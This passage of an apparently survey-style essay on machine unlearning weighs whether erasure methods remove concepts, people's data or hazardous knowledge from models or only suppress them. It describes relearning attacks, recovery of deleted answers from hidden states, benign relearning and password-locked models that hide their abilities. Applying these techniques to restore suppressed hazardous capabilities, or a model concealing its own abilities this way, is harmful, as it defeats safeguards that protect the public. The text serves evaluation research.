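log P(x | A, B) = log P(x) + log P(A | x) + log P(B | x)

To combine features, one starts with the noise prediction made without a prompt and adds the difference that each feature makes. Gandikota and colleagues based ESD on the same arithmetic, using subtraction to express "A and not B". *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) describes another erasure method that builds on this arithmetic. After a concept is subtracted, its parts can still be added together unless the method damages them too.

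The parts from which a model can rebuild an erased concept also belong to many other concepts. Aladawi and colleagues protected the erasure of golf balls better when they built their hardening step from ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs than from tennis balls and footballs. The U-Net evidently draws a golf ball largely with features it also uses for other small, white, round things. To make golf balls impossible to rebuild, a developer would also have to damage the model's ability to draw eggs and pearls. Lu and colleagues similarly ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove the related style of Edvard Munch.

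The more information a test supplies, the more the objection weakens its evidence. Textual inversion looks for a word vector that reproduces example pictures, and people also use it to teach models objects they have never seen. UCE's 71.2% therefore does not prove that the model had stored the concept. Finishing an image that the original model began has the same problem, because the unfinished image may already contain the outline.

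*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) searches for starting noise from which a model with an erased concept will reproduce a given picture. A model with churches erased could reproduce a photograph of a church, but it could also reproduce the same photograph cut into shuffled patches. The paper suggests that the model's ability to generalise conflicts with erasure. A simpler reading is that a model able to reproduce shuffled patches can reproduce almost any picture, so reproducing the intact photograph is little evidence of what it retains about churches.

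Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) address the same problem with a more controlled test in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*. They measured how the original model's internal activations differ between prompts with and without a concept, then added part of that difference to the erased model's activations, without changing its weights or the prompts. They tried this on 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. By their criterion, the concept returned in 40 of them, counting the better of two versions of the test. Random changes of the same kind had almost no effect. The concept returned in 26 of 28 cases for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

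A new test with settings fixed in advance gave weaker results. For cats erased with UCE, 7 of 48 images passed the detector, compared with none of 48 for random changes. The added signal can also produce a concept that the prompt does not mention. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open whether the model retained the concept after erasure or assembled it from the information they supplied. Giving the same signal to a model that had never learned the concept would help settle this.

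Rebuilding is a much less plausible explanation for the return of the celebrities. The name "Jennifer Aniston" does not describe a face, and the fine-tuning images showed other people. The text encoder might supply a little information about her face, because it learned from captioned pictures and many erasure methods leave it unchanged, but that seems unlikely to explain how ESD's model went from 14.4% to 95.0% recognisable portraits. The case against rebuilding is weaker for cars, because the encoder may place "car" near other vehicles that the model can still draw.

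If a never-trained control can also draw the concept from its parts, an erased model could satisfy the definition of removal and still produce the forbidden picture. R would be undefined, because neither model would need any training to draw the concept. The retrained Voicebox posed a similar problem when it imitated ten speakers it had never heard. Removal in this sense is a realistic aim for a particular face or logo, which a model can hardly assemble without having seen it. To keep a broad category such as nudity or weapons from ever appearing, a developer would also have to erase the parts, leaving the model unable to make many harmless images, or rely on suppression.

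## Forgetting people in models that read both images and text

Erasing a celebrity's name from an image generator can leave the model able to draw the face. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, have a similar problem. A user can ask where someone lives by typing the person's name or by showing a photograph, and a developer who blocks one kind of question may leave the model able to answer the other.

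### Two routes to the same fact

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns a picture into vectors, a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model combines them with the question to write the answer. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs. In LLaVA-1.5, a small network turns the encoder's output into the same kind of input as words. InstructBLIP first compresses the picture into 32 tokens, while IDEFICS feeds it into the language model through extra attention layers at many depths.

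A text-only question does not use the image encoder or the connector, so changing only those parts cannot affect the answer. *AIM* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes a model forget people by changing its image encoder. The changed model may no longer give a woman's address when shown her photograph, but it can still give the address to anyone who types her name, which a test using only photographs would miss.

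Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, traced both routes in a LLaVA-1.5 model that they had fine-tuned on facts about invented people. They asked about someone but swapped the photograph or the name for another person's, so that the model lost the answer. They then restored the original activations in one part of the language model at a time and measured

effect = log-probability of the right answer with that part restored − log-probability without it

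The largest effects were in the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. These effects were in layers 0 to 5 of the 32-layer language model for names, and in layers 7 to 12 for faces. Ko and colleagues also copied weights from the fine-tuned model into the original model, which had never learned the facts. Copying only the feed-forward weights gave about 80% of the improvement from copying both the feed-forward and attention weights.

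The two routes therefore enter the language model at different depths, and much of the information they lead to is stored in that model. It is less clear whether they share one store or use two that partly overlap. These facts came from a single round of fine-tuning, so the pattern may be less tidy for real people, who appear in many contexts during pre-training.

### Benchmarks with invented people

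Researchers often test forgetting on invented people because they can control exactly what a model learns about them. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark with 500 invented profiles with computer-generated portraits. Each profile has seven questions that come with the portrait and seven that use only text. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the invented profiles and then make it forget 5%, 10% or 15% of them. The benchmark also contains reworded questions, portraits in new poses, and 153 real celebrities whom the model should still know afterwards.

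The first results were poor. When LLaVA had to forget 5% of the people, gradient ascent lowered the share of blanks it filled in correctly about them from 25.8% to 17.2%. It also damaged the model's memory of the people it was meant to remember, for whom the share fell slightly more, from 27.8% to 19.0%.

Liu and colleagues also compared gradient ascent on text alone with gradient ascent on text and portraits together. On multiple-choice questions, including the portraits worked better when the question had a picture, and text alone worked better when it didn't. On written-answer and fill-in-the-blank questions, text alone reduced correct answers more, whether or not the question had a picture. But it also did more harm to answers about other people, so some of the apparent transfer from text to images may be general damage to the model.

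Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) built *CLEAR* from TOFU, a text-only benchmark with 20 questions on each of 200 invented authors. They gave each author a face matching their age, gender and ethnicity, and generated 3,770 captioned pictures. They also trained a reference model without data about the people to be forgotten.

The table shows how much the models retained after unlearning from text, pictures or both. The scores run from 0 to 1 and come largely from tasks with pictures. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.35 for the people to be forgotten and 0.51 for the others. The reference model scored 0.19 and 0.51, respectively.

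| Method | Forgotten: text | Forgotten: pictures | Forgotten: both | Others: text | Others: pictures | Others: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| LLMU | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| NPO | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

DPO, which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer, shows the largest gap between pictures and text. With pictures it came close to the reference model, but with text alone the score for the people to be forgotten rose. NPO, a gentler variant of gradient ascent, made some progress with either modality alone but destroyed the model's knowledge of everyone when given both.

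These results are not very stable. Dontsov and colleagues tested gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on people the model should still remember to gradient ascent. In two of their comparisons using both text and pictures, it reduced both scores to zero in one but left them at 0.37 and 0.51 in the other. *MMUnlearner* (2025) also found results on CLEAR less stable than those on MLLMU-Bench.

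Dontsov and colleagues also measured how close each model came to exact unlearning by comparing its answer probabilities with the reference model's, where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.85 before any unlearning, and no unlearning method scored higher.

### Extracting deleted answers

Invented profiles cannot be used to study what happens to knowledge from pre-training. In *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025) studied this with UnLOK-VQA, a set of 500 questions that require a picture and outside knowledge. They used LoRA to edit one layer of LLaVA-1.5's language model, deleting answers the model could previously give. They then tried to recover the answers by changing the picture, the question or both, or by translating the model's hidden states (its activations in intermediate layers) into words. An attempt succeeded if the deleted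 answer was among its 20 candidate answers.

| How the edit deleted the answer | Changed picture | Changed question | Both changed | Best reading of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained the model to say "I don't know" | 68.2% | 79.3% | 78.9% | 93.0% |
| Taught it a false answer | 36.6% | 42.5% | 48.5% | 47.7% |
| Made the answer less probable | 32.0% | 39.0% | 45.5% | 30.0% |
| Made intermediate layers uncertain | 30.4% | 40.2% | 43.1% | 18.5% |
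| Pushed the answer out of intermediate layers | 5.8% | 10.1% | 15.7% | 13.3% |

Changing both the picture and the question usually recovered more than changing either one, so testing them separately can underestimate what remains. The model in the "I don't know" row had learned to withhold the answer, much as GPT-4o refuses to identify speakers, but its hidden states still revealed the answer in 93% of cases.

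The most successful edit was trained directly against the kind of reading that the hidden-state test uses, so its result with changed inputs is more informative than its result on that test. Twenty candidates will also sometimes include the right answer by luck, so the rates are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how much knowledge survived.

Patil and colleagues also applied their best method to the connector instead of the language model. The recovery rate when both the image and the text were changed rose from 15.7% to 57.3%. This agrees with Ko and colleagues' finding that the language model stores much of the knowledge.

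### Does unlearning in text carry over to pictures?

The best evidence that training on text carries over to pictures comes from work on refusing harmful requests. Balaji and colleagues trained the language-model part of LLaVA, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS on text alone. Afterwards, fewer than 5% of harmful requests in pictures succeeded with each model. They note that Chakraborty and colleagues had found similar transfer in 2024. Training on pictures carried over to text less reliably. As measured by a safety classifier, 13.9% of text requests still succeeded with LLaVA, 9.7% with IDEFICS and 2.8% with InstructBLIP.

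This is a much easier kind of transfer than forgetting a person. The test pictures contained written requests, so a model that could read them received much the same words as in a text prompt, whereas a photograph of a face does not contain the person's name. The model had also been trained to give a standard refusal, which it could reuse for any request it recognised as harmful. Even so, much of the suppressed behaviour returned when Balaji and colleagues varied how the text looked. They concluded that the training may have mainly changed when the models refused.

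Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, tested how well knowledge about people transfers between images and text. They taught Gemma 3 the names of 100 invented people, from either pictures or written descriptions of their appearance, then tested it on new examples of both kinds. What the model learned in one modality carried over only partly to the other. More varied examples and larger models improved accuracy but did not close the gap between modalities.

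Wen and colleagues then made the model unlearn each name by training it to give a different one, because gradient ascent had done too much damage. The model had trouble forgetting a name through a different modality from the one in which it had learned it. For example, training on text did not reliably make the model forget a name it had learned from photographs.

The two findings are compatible. A refusal can carry over from one modality to the other if the model recognises the same kind of request in both. To make a model forget a person, training has to change its responses to two quite different inputs, the person's face and their name or description, and changing one response does not necessarily change the other.

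### Other ways to reach the same person

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces IDUnlearn-Bench, a benchmark of 60 invented people with portraits, fingerprints, documents and relationships. It tests whether a model can give a person's attributes, identify who a record or picture belongs to, and work out identities or relationships from several clues.

The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen3-VL after unlearning five people with the method from *MMUnlearner*, which changes only the weights most relevant to those people. Sun and colleagues restricted the changes to either the language or the image side of the model. They also tested the original model, which had never learned the profiles. The last column shows results for the other 55 people.

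| Model | Attributes | Identity | Combined clues | Attributes of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, never trained on profiles | 10.5% | 20.9% | 24.4% | 9.5% |
| 4B, before unlearning | 98.6% | 70.0% | 71.1% | 100.0% |
| 4B, language side edited | 44.8% | 49.1% | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| 4B, image side edited | 50.5% | 55.5% | 48.9% | 89.8% |
| 8B, never trained on profiles | 8.1% | 13.6% | 28.9% | 7.7% |
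| 8B, before unlearning | 98.6% | 70.0% | 71.1% | 100.0% |
| 8B, language side edited | 14.3% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 64.0% |
| 8B, image side edited | 19.5% | 15.5% | 31.1% | 62.8% |

In the 4B model, editing the language side more than halved correct answers about attributes but did not reduce success with combined clues. Editing both sides did not help, since the model still answered 57.6% of attribute questions correctly, more than after either edit alone.

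Sun and colleagues' conclusion that identities survive unlearning looks too strong for the 8B model. The model scored 33.3% on combined clues, which is well above zero, but the never-trained control scored 28.9%. Some answers are easy to guess; for example, 41 of the 60 people take no medication. The 8B model came fairly close to the control on all three kinds of question, but it also lost roughly a third of the attributes of people it was meant to retain.

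How much the model forgot also depended on the direction of the question. Sun and colleagues tested facts that the model had known both ways, from person to attribute and from attribute to person. After they edited the language side of the 8B model, it could still name the attribute when given the person in 4% of cases, but it could name the person when given the attribute in 60%. The 2B and 4B models showed the same pattern, although each of their percentages could come from as few as five or six facts.

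Sun and colleagues also report that unlearning can make a model better at linking two pictures or records of the same person. In the 2B model, the rate of correct links for forgotten people rose from 42.5% to 92.5% after the language side was edited. But every pair in this test matched, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. The rate for people who were not forgotten also rose, from 34.1% to 73.6%, so the model may just have become more likely to answer yes.

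### Relearning tests with pictures

In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning with real celebrities whom Qwen2.5-VL already recognised. They made the model forget three people and remember seven, using methods that changed all the weights, only those in the image encoder, or a selected subset of the weights.

The wording of the question made a large difference even before relearning. RAZOR, which edited the image encoder, stopped the model from naming the forgotten people in 94% of pictures. But when the question supplied the name and asked whether the picture showed that person, the model still said yes 93% of the time. With HFRU, another encoder method, the model failed to name the three forgotten celebrities in 99.7% of pictures and failed to say yes 96.0% of the time, and it still recognised the other seven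 people. But HFRU does not change the language model, so the model can still say as much about the three celebrities as before when asked about them by name without a picture.

Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on photographs of the forgotten people. With most methods, the model began to name them again. For SLUG, which edits selected weights, fine-tuning on 1% of the photographs (about a dozen) reversed more than 80% of the forgetting. With the selective method from *MMUnlearner*, the forgetting lasted until the fine-tuning used at least half of the photographs. Unlike in many of the experiments with image generators, fine-tuning on up to 1,000 unrelated pictures did not reverse the forgetting, but it did make the model worse at recognising the other seven people.

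The fine-tuning and the test used the same people, and there was no control model that had never been trained on them. The models may therefore have learned some faces from scratch during fine-tuning, though a dozen photographs seems very few for that.

Ko and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning on some of the forgotten people and testing on the rest. All the methods they compared had edited the language model of Qwen2.5-VL. Their own method, PAVA, edits only the feed-forward blocks that mattered most for faces. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose on questions about forgotten people who were not in the fine-tuning data.

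| Method | 10% of people used | 20% used | 30% used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | +8.0 | +20.8 | +30.4 |
| NPO | +4.3 | +10.0 | +11.8 |
| Gradient difference | +2.9 | +3.3 | +7.8 |
| KL minimisation | −1.0 | +5.0 | +7.8 |
| PAVA | +2.2 | +1.7 | +2.9 |

Gradient ascent had lowered correct answers from 84% to 40%, so a 30-point rise recovers about two-thirds of the loss. One invented person's profile reveals little about another's, apart from common answers that a model might guess. Most of the recovered facts must therefore have survived in the weights, so this is good evidence of suppression.

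PAVA's small rise is encouraging but does not establish removal, as Ko and colleagues acknowledge. The model still answered 36% of questions about the forgotten people correctly before the relearning test. The reported scores come from questions with pictures, and PAVA had chosen its layers for the face route. The scores therefore don't show whether the model could still recall the same facts when given a person's name, or whether it could do so after fine-tuning.

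MLLMU-Bench already has the questions needed to test whether unlearning removes facts about a person or only stops the model from retrieving them when shown the person's face. After unlearning, researchers could fine-tune the model on other people, using pictures in one run and text in another, and ask about the forgotten people by face and by name after each run. They would do the same with a control model that had never learned about those people. If the unlearned model matched the control when asked by face but recovered facts much faster than the control when asked by name, then testing by face alone would have wrongly suggested that the facts were gone.

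## Relearning tests on language models

Vision-language models and some speech models, such as Qwen3-Omni, are built around a language model, so knowledge that survives unlearning in text is likely to survive in a multimodal system built on the same model. Text also allows more controlled experiments, because researchers can write hundreds of unrelated facts, check the answers automatically and, in some cases, compare the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts.

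### Testing on facts left out of the fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been 1949, and a developer had trained a model on that fact and then made it unlearn the answer. If unlearning removes the answer, nobody should be able to tell from the final weights which of the two years the model had learned. With Y for the answer, θ for the weights after training and U for the unlearning procedure, this means

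I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test. They randomly divide the facts the model was meant to forget into two groups, T and V, fine-tune the unlearned model on T, and test it on V. They choose facts that do not help anyone guess the others. For example, knowing the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain does not help anyone guess when Pac-Man came out. If the model can answer questions about V again, it must therefore have kept those facts. Fine-tuning on T can bring them back because the unlearning treated both groups alike, so undoing whatever hides T may also undo what hides V.

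Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts: the years of 20th-century events, general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, hazardous-knowledge questions from WMDP, and invented birthdays. They kept 785 of WMDP's 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity, after filtering out similar questions and those that tested a skill. Each set had five groups of 157 facts, four for T and one for V. They used plain sentences for unlearning and four-option multiple-choice questions for fine-tuning and testing.

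Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which disturbs the activations in some layers when a prompt concerns the forbidden material. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same fine-tuning

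For knowledge from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

The 88% recovery rate is a share of the original model's accuracy, which includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, the unlearned model would have scored 70.4%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the original would be 55 points above chance and the unlearned model 45.4 points above, which is a recovery rate of 83%. Each accuracy also has a margin of error of up to 5.5 points, because the two runs had only 314 test questions between them. Neither the guessing nor the margin of error changes the conclusion that most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

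Stronger unlearning did not remove the facts. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%, leaving the model nearly useless, yet fine-tuning still restored high accuracy on the years it was meant to forget. They also tested RepNoise, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning. After searching a wider range of learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

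### Why invented facts are easier to remove

The birthdays were an exception. The people were invented, so Deeb and Roger had to teach the model their birthdays by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% after unlearning with gradient difference or wrong answers, but it was still high after unlearning with RMU. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the fine-tuning used to test recovery. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what a model without the knowledge would get.

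An earlier version of the experiment gave the opposite result. In that version, some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, which Deeb and Roger noticed after a reviewer asked about duplicates. After they corrected the names, most of the recovery under those two methods disappeared.

This is a reason for caution about benchmarks that use invented people, such as TOFU, CLEAR and MLLMU-Bench. Ren and colleagues also consider knowledge added by fine-tuning more separate and easier to control than knowledge from pre-training. If forgotten facts return in such a benchmark, that is still good evidence of suppression, but a method that passes the test may do worse on real celebrities.

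The design also requires facts that reveal nothing about each other, so it can't test skills such as coding, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. Practice on some programming problems helps with others, and practice imitating some voices helps with imitating others. Tests of a general skill therefore still need a control model that was never trained on that skill.

Later studies mostly agree that unlearning is fragile, and some use better baselines for comparison. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on the forgotten TOFU facts and compared them with a retrained model. Its own method slowed relearning more than gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training, but less than retraining. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) also uses a retrained model, fine-tuned the same way, as its standard for unlearning, but it studies knowledge graphs (databases of linked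 facts) instead of language models.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reused the set of historical years. It argues that unlearning is fragile because existing methods mainly change the strongest patterns in a model's activations, which fine-tuning easily restores. Its own method targets weaker patterns and reduces recovery.

### A hidden ability that is known to exist

If a relearning test recovers nothing, the ability may be gone or the test may be too weak. Laboratories address this problem with a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test should detect. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built a positive control for language models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*.

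Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In one case, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters wrote good code with the password and otherwise imitated the poor code of Pythia-1B. The good code proves that the model has the ability, but someone without the password would see only poor code. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on correct answers to prompts without the password.

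For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single example often restored most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to solve thousands of different mathematics problems, so it must have brought out an existing ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a short answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. Training on one branch of mathematics also restored the others, even when each branch had a different password.

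Relearning was less successful when the examples came from a weaker model. The locked model outperformed the weaker one but often remained well below its hidden level of ability. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers, restored most of the programming ability. It worked less well for mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward. A test with poor examples, or none, can therefore miss an ability that is present.

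Password training is an imperfect analogy for ordinary post-training because it continues to reward the hidden ability whenever the password appears. Training against an unwanted behaviour usually gives the model no reason to keep the skill. GPT-4o may be closer to the password case, because its post-training apparently kept rewarding it for copying a voice.

Greenblatt and colleagues point out other differences. A password needs only a simple rule, while a naturally hidden ability may depend on context in more complicated ways. They had also trained the strong model specifically for most of the tasks, which may have made its ability unusually easy to bring out. A lock added by fine-tuning may also be superficial. To check this, they trained very small models from scratch, with the lock in place from the start, on a task of applying a series of simple functions. Unlocking these models took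 two to four times as much data, but still only a small amount.

Deeb and Roger built a more demanding positive control. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then changed only the second half to make the model forget some people's birthdays and retain others'. The first half still contained everything it had learned, but accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays, compared with 82% on the retained ones. Fine-tuning on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other forgotten birthdays to 83%.

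This resembles the speaker-unlearning experiments on Voicebox, where the goal was also to suppress particular speakers and spare others. The test can evidently detect such selective hiding. However, Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because restoring one fact would not help restore the others.

### Harmless training that restores forgotten facts

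Unlearned facts can also return when the fine-tuning data has nothing to do with them, which researchers call benign relearning. In the speech model Voicebox, for example, the second round of speaker unlearning largely restored the first speaker's voice. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* argues that in language models the effect depends more on sentence form than on topic. Researchers had mostly explained it by topic, expecting, for instance, that general text about Harry Potter would bring back passages a model had unlearned.

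The paper first re-examines BLUR, a benchmark whose results had supported the topic explanation. BLUR's tests used one training pass through each dataset, so larger datasets gave the model more training steps. When the paper used equal numbers of steps and counted the best result reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as text about Harry Potter did.

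The main experiment used a Llama 2 model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. The test asked for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and birth date. One fine-tuning set had the same topic but a different form, with other questions about the ten authors. The other had the same form but a different topic, asking for the full names of authors the model was meant to remember. To measure how alike two sentences are in form, the paper uses

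similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other) ÷ (length of the longer sentence)

The questions with the same form had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for those on the same topic. These are the shares of forgotten names that the models produced:

| Fine-tuning steps | Unlearned, same topic | Unlearned, same form | Never trained on the ten, either set |
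|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

This is strong evidence of suppression. The fine-tuning data could not have taught the names, since a control model that had never known them learned none. The exact percentages are very uncertain, because the scores move in steps of 10%, which suggests the test had only about ten questions. Surprisingly, the questions on the same topic did not help, even though they contained the forgotten names.

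The paper explains this by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and keywords, here the name. During unlearning, the template's probability fell faster than the name's. When the unlearned model was given the answer up to the name, it supplied the correct name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mainly stopped the model from starting its answer, and its ability to produce the name was largely unaffected. Fine-tuning on questions of the same form restored the usual opening, after which the model produced the name.

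This may partly explain Deeb and Roger's results too, because T and V always had the same multiple-choice format. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, they could restore forgotten business questions by training on subjects as distant as chemistry.

TOFU's facts come from fine-tuning and have unusually repetitive wording, so the paper also tested knowledge from pre-training. After a model had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, questions about other fictional worlds, such as one about Frodo Baggins's birthday, restored its answers to ten Harry Potter questions. Some scores exceeded those from before unlearning. Text about Harry Potter had little effect, although it contained at least part of the answer to five of the questions. This evidence is weaker than the TOFU result because GPT-4o graded the answers and there was no control model that had never read Harry Potter.

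The proposed remedy is to paraphrase the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning, so that the model can't succeed just by blocking one wording. The names no longer returned after 50 steps of this unlearning. When given the beginning of the answer, the model produced 30% of the names after 25 steps and none later. The method also did less damage to the model's knowledge of other authors.

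The relearning result probably overstates the improvement. Paraphrasing lowered the similarity between the forgotten questions and the fine-tuning questions from 0.45 to 0.22, about the level at which the questions on the same topic had restored nothing. It therefore weakened the test as well as strengthening the unlearning. A fairer test would paraphrase the fine-tuning questions in the same varied ways. The test with the supplied opening is better evidence, because the paraphrased examples kept the original wording of the answers.

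Refusal training was less durable than unlearning. Models that had learned to say "I don't know" stopped giving the names sooner, but they recovered almost completely within a few steps of fine-tuning on questions of the same form. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO recovered less. GPT-4o's training to decline requests to identify speakers is a form of refusal training.

A theoretical paper, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), offers a compatible explanation. Training on related text can push a model towards the hidden answers more strongly than away from them, even if the text does not contain those answers. But the theory covers only knowledge added by fine-tuning, not knowledge from pre-training.

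### The November 2026 test on hazardous biology

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tried to make unlearning more selective and harder to reverse. Their method, LOCUS, compares a model's activations for hazardous questions and similar harmless ones to find the parts that matter most for the hazardous ones. It then changes only those parts, avoiding directions that other abilities depend on. On the language model Qwen3-8B, LOCUS preserved 95.8% of general performance, compared with 87.4% for gradient ascent applied to the whole model.

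To test recovery, Das and Roy used LoRA to fine-tune the unlearned models on 100 biology questions from WMDP that were not in the test set. The original Qwen3-8B had scored 64.8% on the test questions. The last column shows how much of the accuracy lost through unlearning had returned:

| Method | Before fine-tuning | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
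| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 99% |
| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 49.8% | 58.2% | 62.1% | 64.1% | 97% |
| Editing activations | 42.3% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 96% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 76% |

Gradient ascent lost 85% of its effect within 25 steps. LOCUS lasted longer, and the model treated with it took 100 steps to reach an accuracy that the gradient-ascent model passed between steps 10 and 25. But LOCUS had lost about three-quarters of its effect by the end of the test, and accuracy was still rising. Results were similar for Gemma 3 and Phi-4-mini, where LOCUS lost about 74% of its effect in each model. Das and Roy describe the recovery as "delayed rather than prevented".

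The difference between 58.4% and the original 64.8% is also less certain than the reported error of ±1.0 suggests. That error covers variation between three runs but not the uncertainty from the limited number of questions. Das and Roy reserved 20% of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions for testing, or about 255, so the 6.4-point difference amounts to about 16 questions. A score near 58% on a test of that size has a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. Averaging three runs would reduce the margin if each used different questions, but the original model's score varied by only 0.4 points between runs, which suggests that the runs largely used the same ones. The 16.5-point gap between LOCUS and gradient ascent at step 25 is still large enough to be convincing.

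Das and Roy do not report results for a control model that never had the knowledge, or for the original model after the same fine-tuning, so some of the increase may be new learning. Deeb and Roger discarded most of WMDP because it contains many closely related questions, but Das and Roy do not describe a similar step. New learning could make LOCUS look less durable than it is. But it can't easily explain why models treated with the other methods recovered so much faster, because all the models were fine-tuned on the same questions.

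They also trained a simple classifier to read the correct answers from the model's intermediate activations. After LOCUS, the classifier was right about 31.5% of the time in the layers LOCUS had edited, close to the 25% expected by chance. Someone relying on this result alone might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but 100 steps of fine-tuning restored much of the model's performance.

Gemma 3 also accepts images, but Das and Roy tested it only with text. They did not examine whether a question in an image would get around the unlearning.

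### Is relearning a fair standard?

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that relearning tests may measure the wrong thing, because some give a model so much new information that they teach it the forgotten material again. They also find that results differ greatly between tasks, and conclude that current tests may both overstate and understate how well unlearning works. They recommend adding as little information as possible during a test.

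This objection applies most strongly to tests that fine-tune on the forgotten facts themselves and have no control. It applies much less to Deeb and Roger's design, and hardly at all to the TOFU experiment in which the control learned none of the names.

The other objection is that relearning sets too high a standard for products whose users cannot fine-tune the model. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) points out that restoring knowledge is harder for someone who can only send queries, especially if the provider restricts fine-tuning and monitors use. Some methods do well only in tests without fine-tuning. *BLADE* (2026) had the best overall score of eight methods in one such test on TOFU, but its effect weakened after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten facts.

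Deeb and Roger accept part of this objection: safety may not require removing information, and making it hard enough to access could suffice. They test for removal anyway because nobody can try every prompt, so evaluators tend to overestimate how well a model resists prompts designed to get around its training. No prompt can recover information that has been removed. However, a fact that returns after fine-tuning may still be impossible to recover with any prompt a user could write.

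The objection is therefore strongest when the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer offers no fine-tuning service, and an occasional failure would be tolerable. A voice assistant that must not imitate its users is a reasonable example. Even then, the developer should repeat its ordinary tests whenever it trains the model further, since harmless training can bring a suppressed behaviour back.

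A developer should also test the version of the model it runs. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, and *FIT to Forget* (2026) explains how this can undo unlearning. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 2.301 to 2.304. If the compressed format stores both as 2.3, the change disappears. Unlearning that alters many weights only slightly is especially vulnerable.

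The objection is weaker when customers can fine-tune a model through the developer's service, even if they never see the weights. The developer can reject training data about the forbidden subject, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* warns that harmless data with the same sentence form as that data is much harder to screen out. Rejecting it would also block many legitimate customers. Before offering such a service, a developer should test whether ordinary training data restores the suppressed capability.

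The objection fails for published weights, and the 100 steps that largely reversed LOCUS are little training. Many people also compress such models to run them on their own computers, so they could undo the unlearning by accident. Slower relearning is still useful if it makes the capability harder for a casual user to recover, but it won't stop someone who is prepared to train for longer.

The objection that customers cannot fine-tune the model also fails when a company promises to delete someone's data from it, because that promise is about what remains in the model. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) notes that the company running the service has full access to the weights. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, a handful of images was enough to restore performance on a forgotten class.

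## What suppression looks like inside a network

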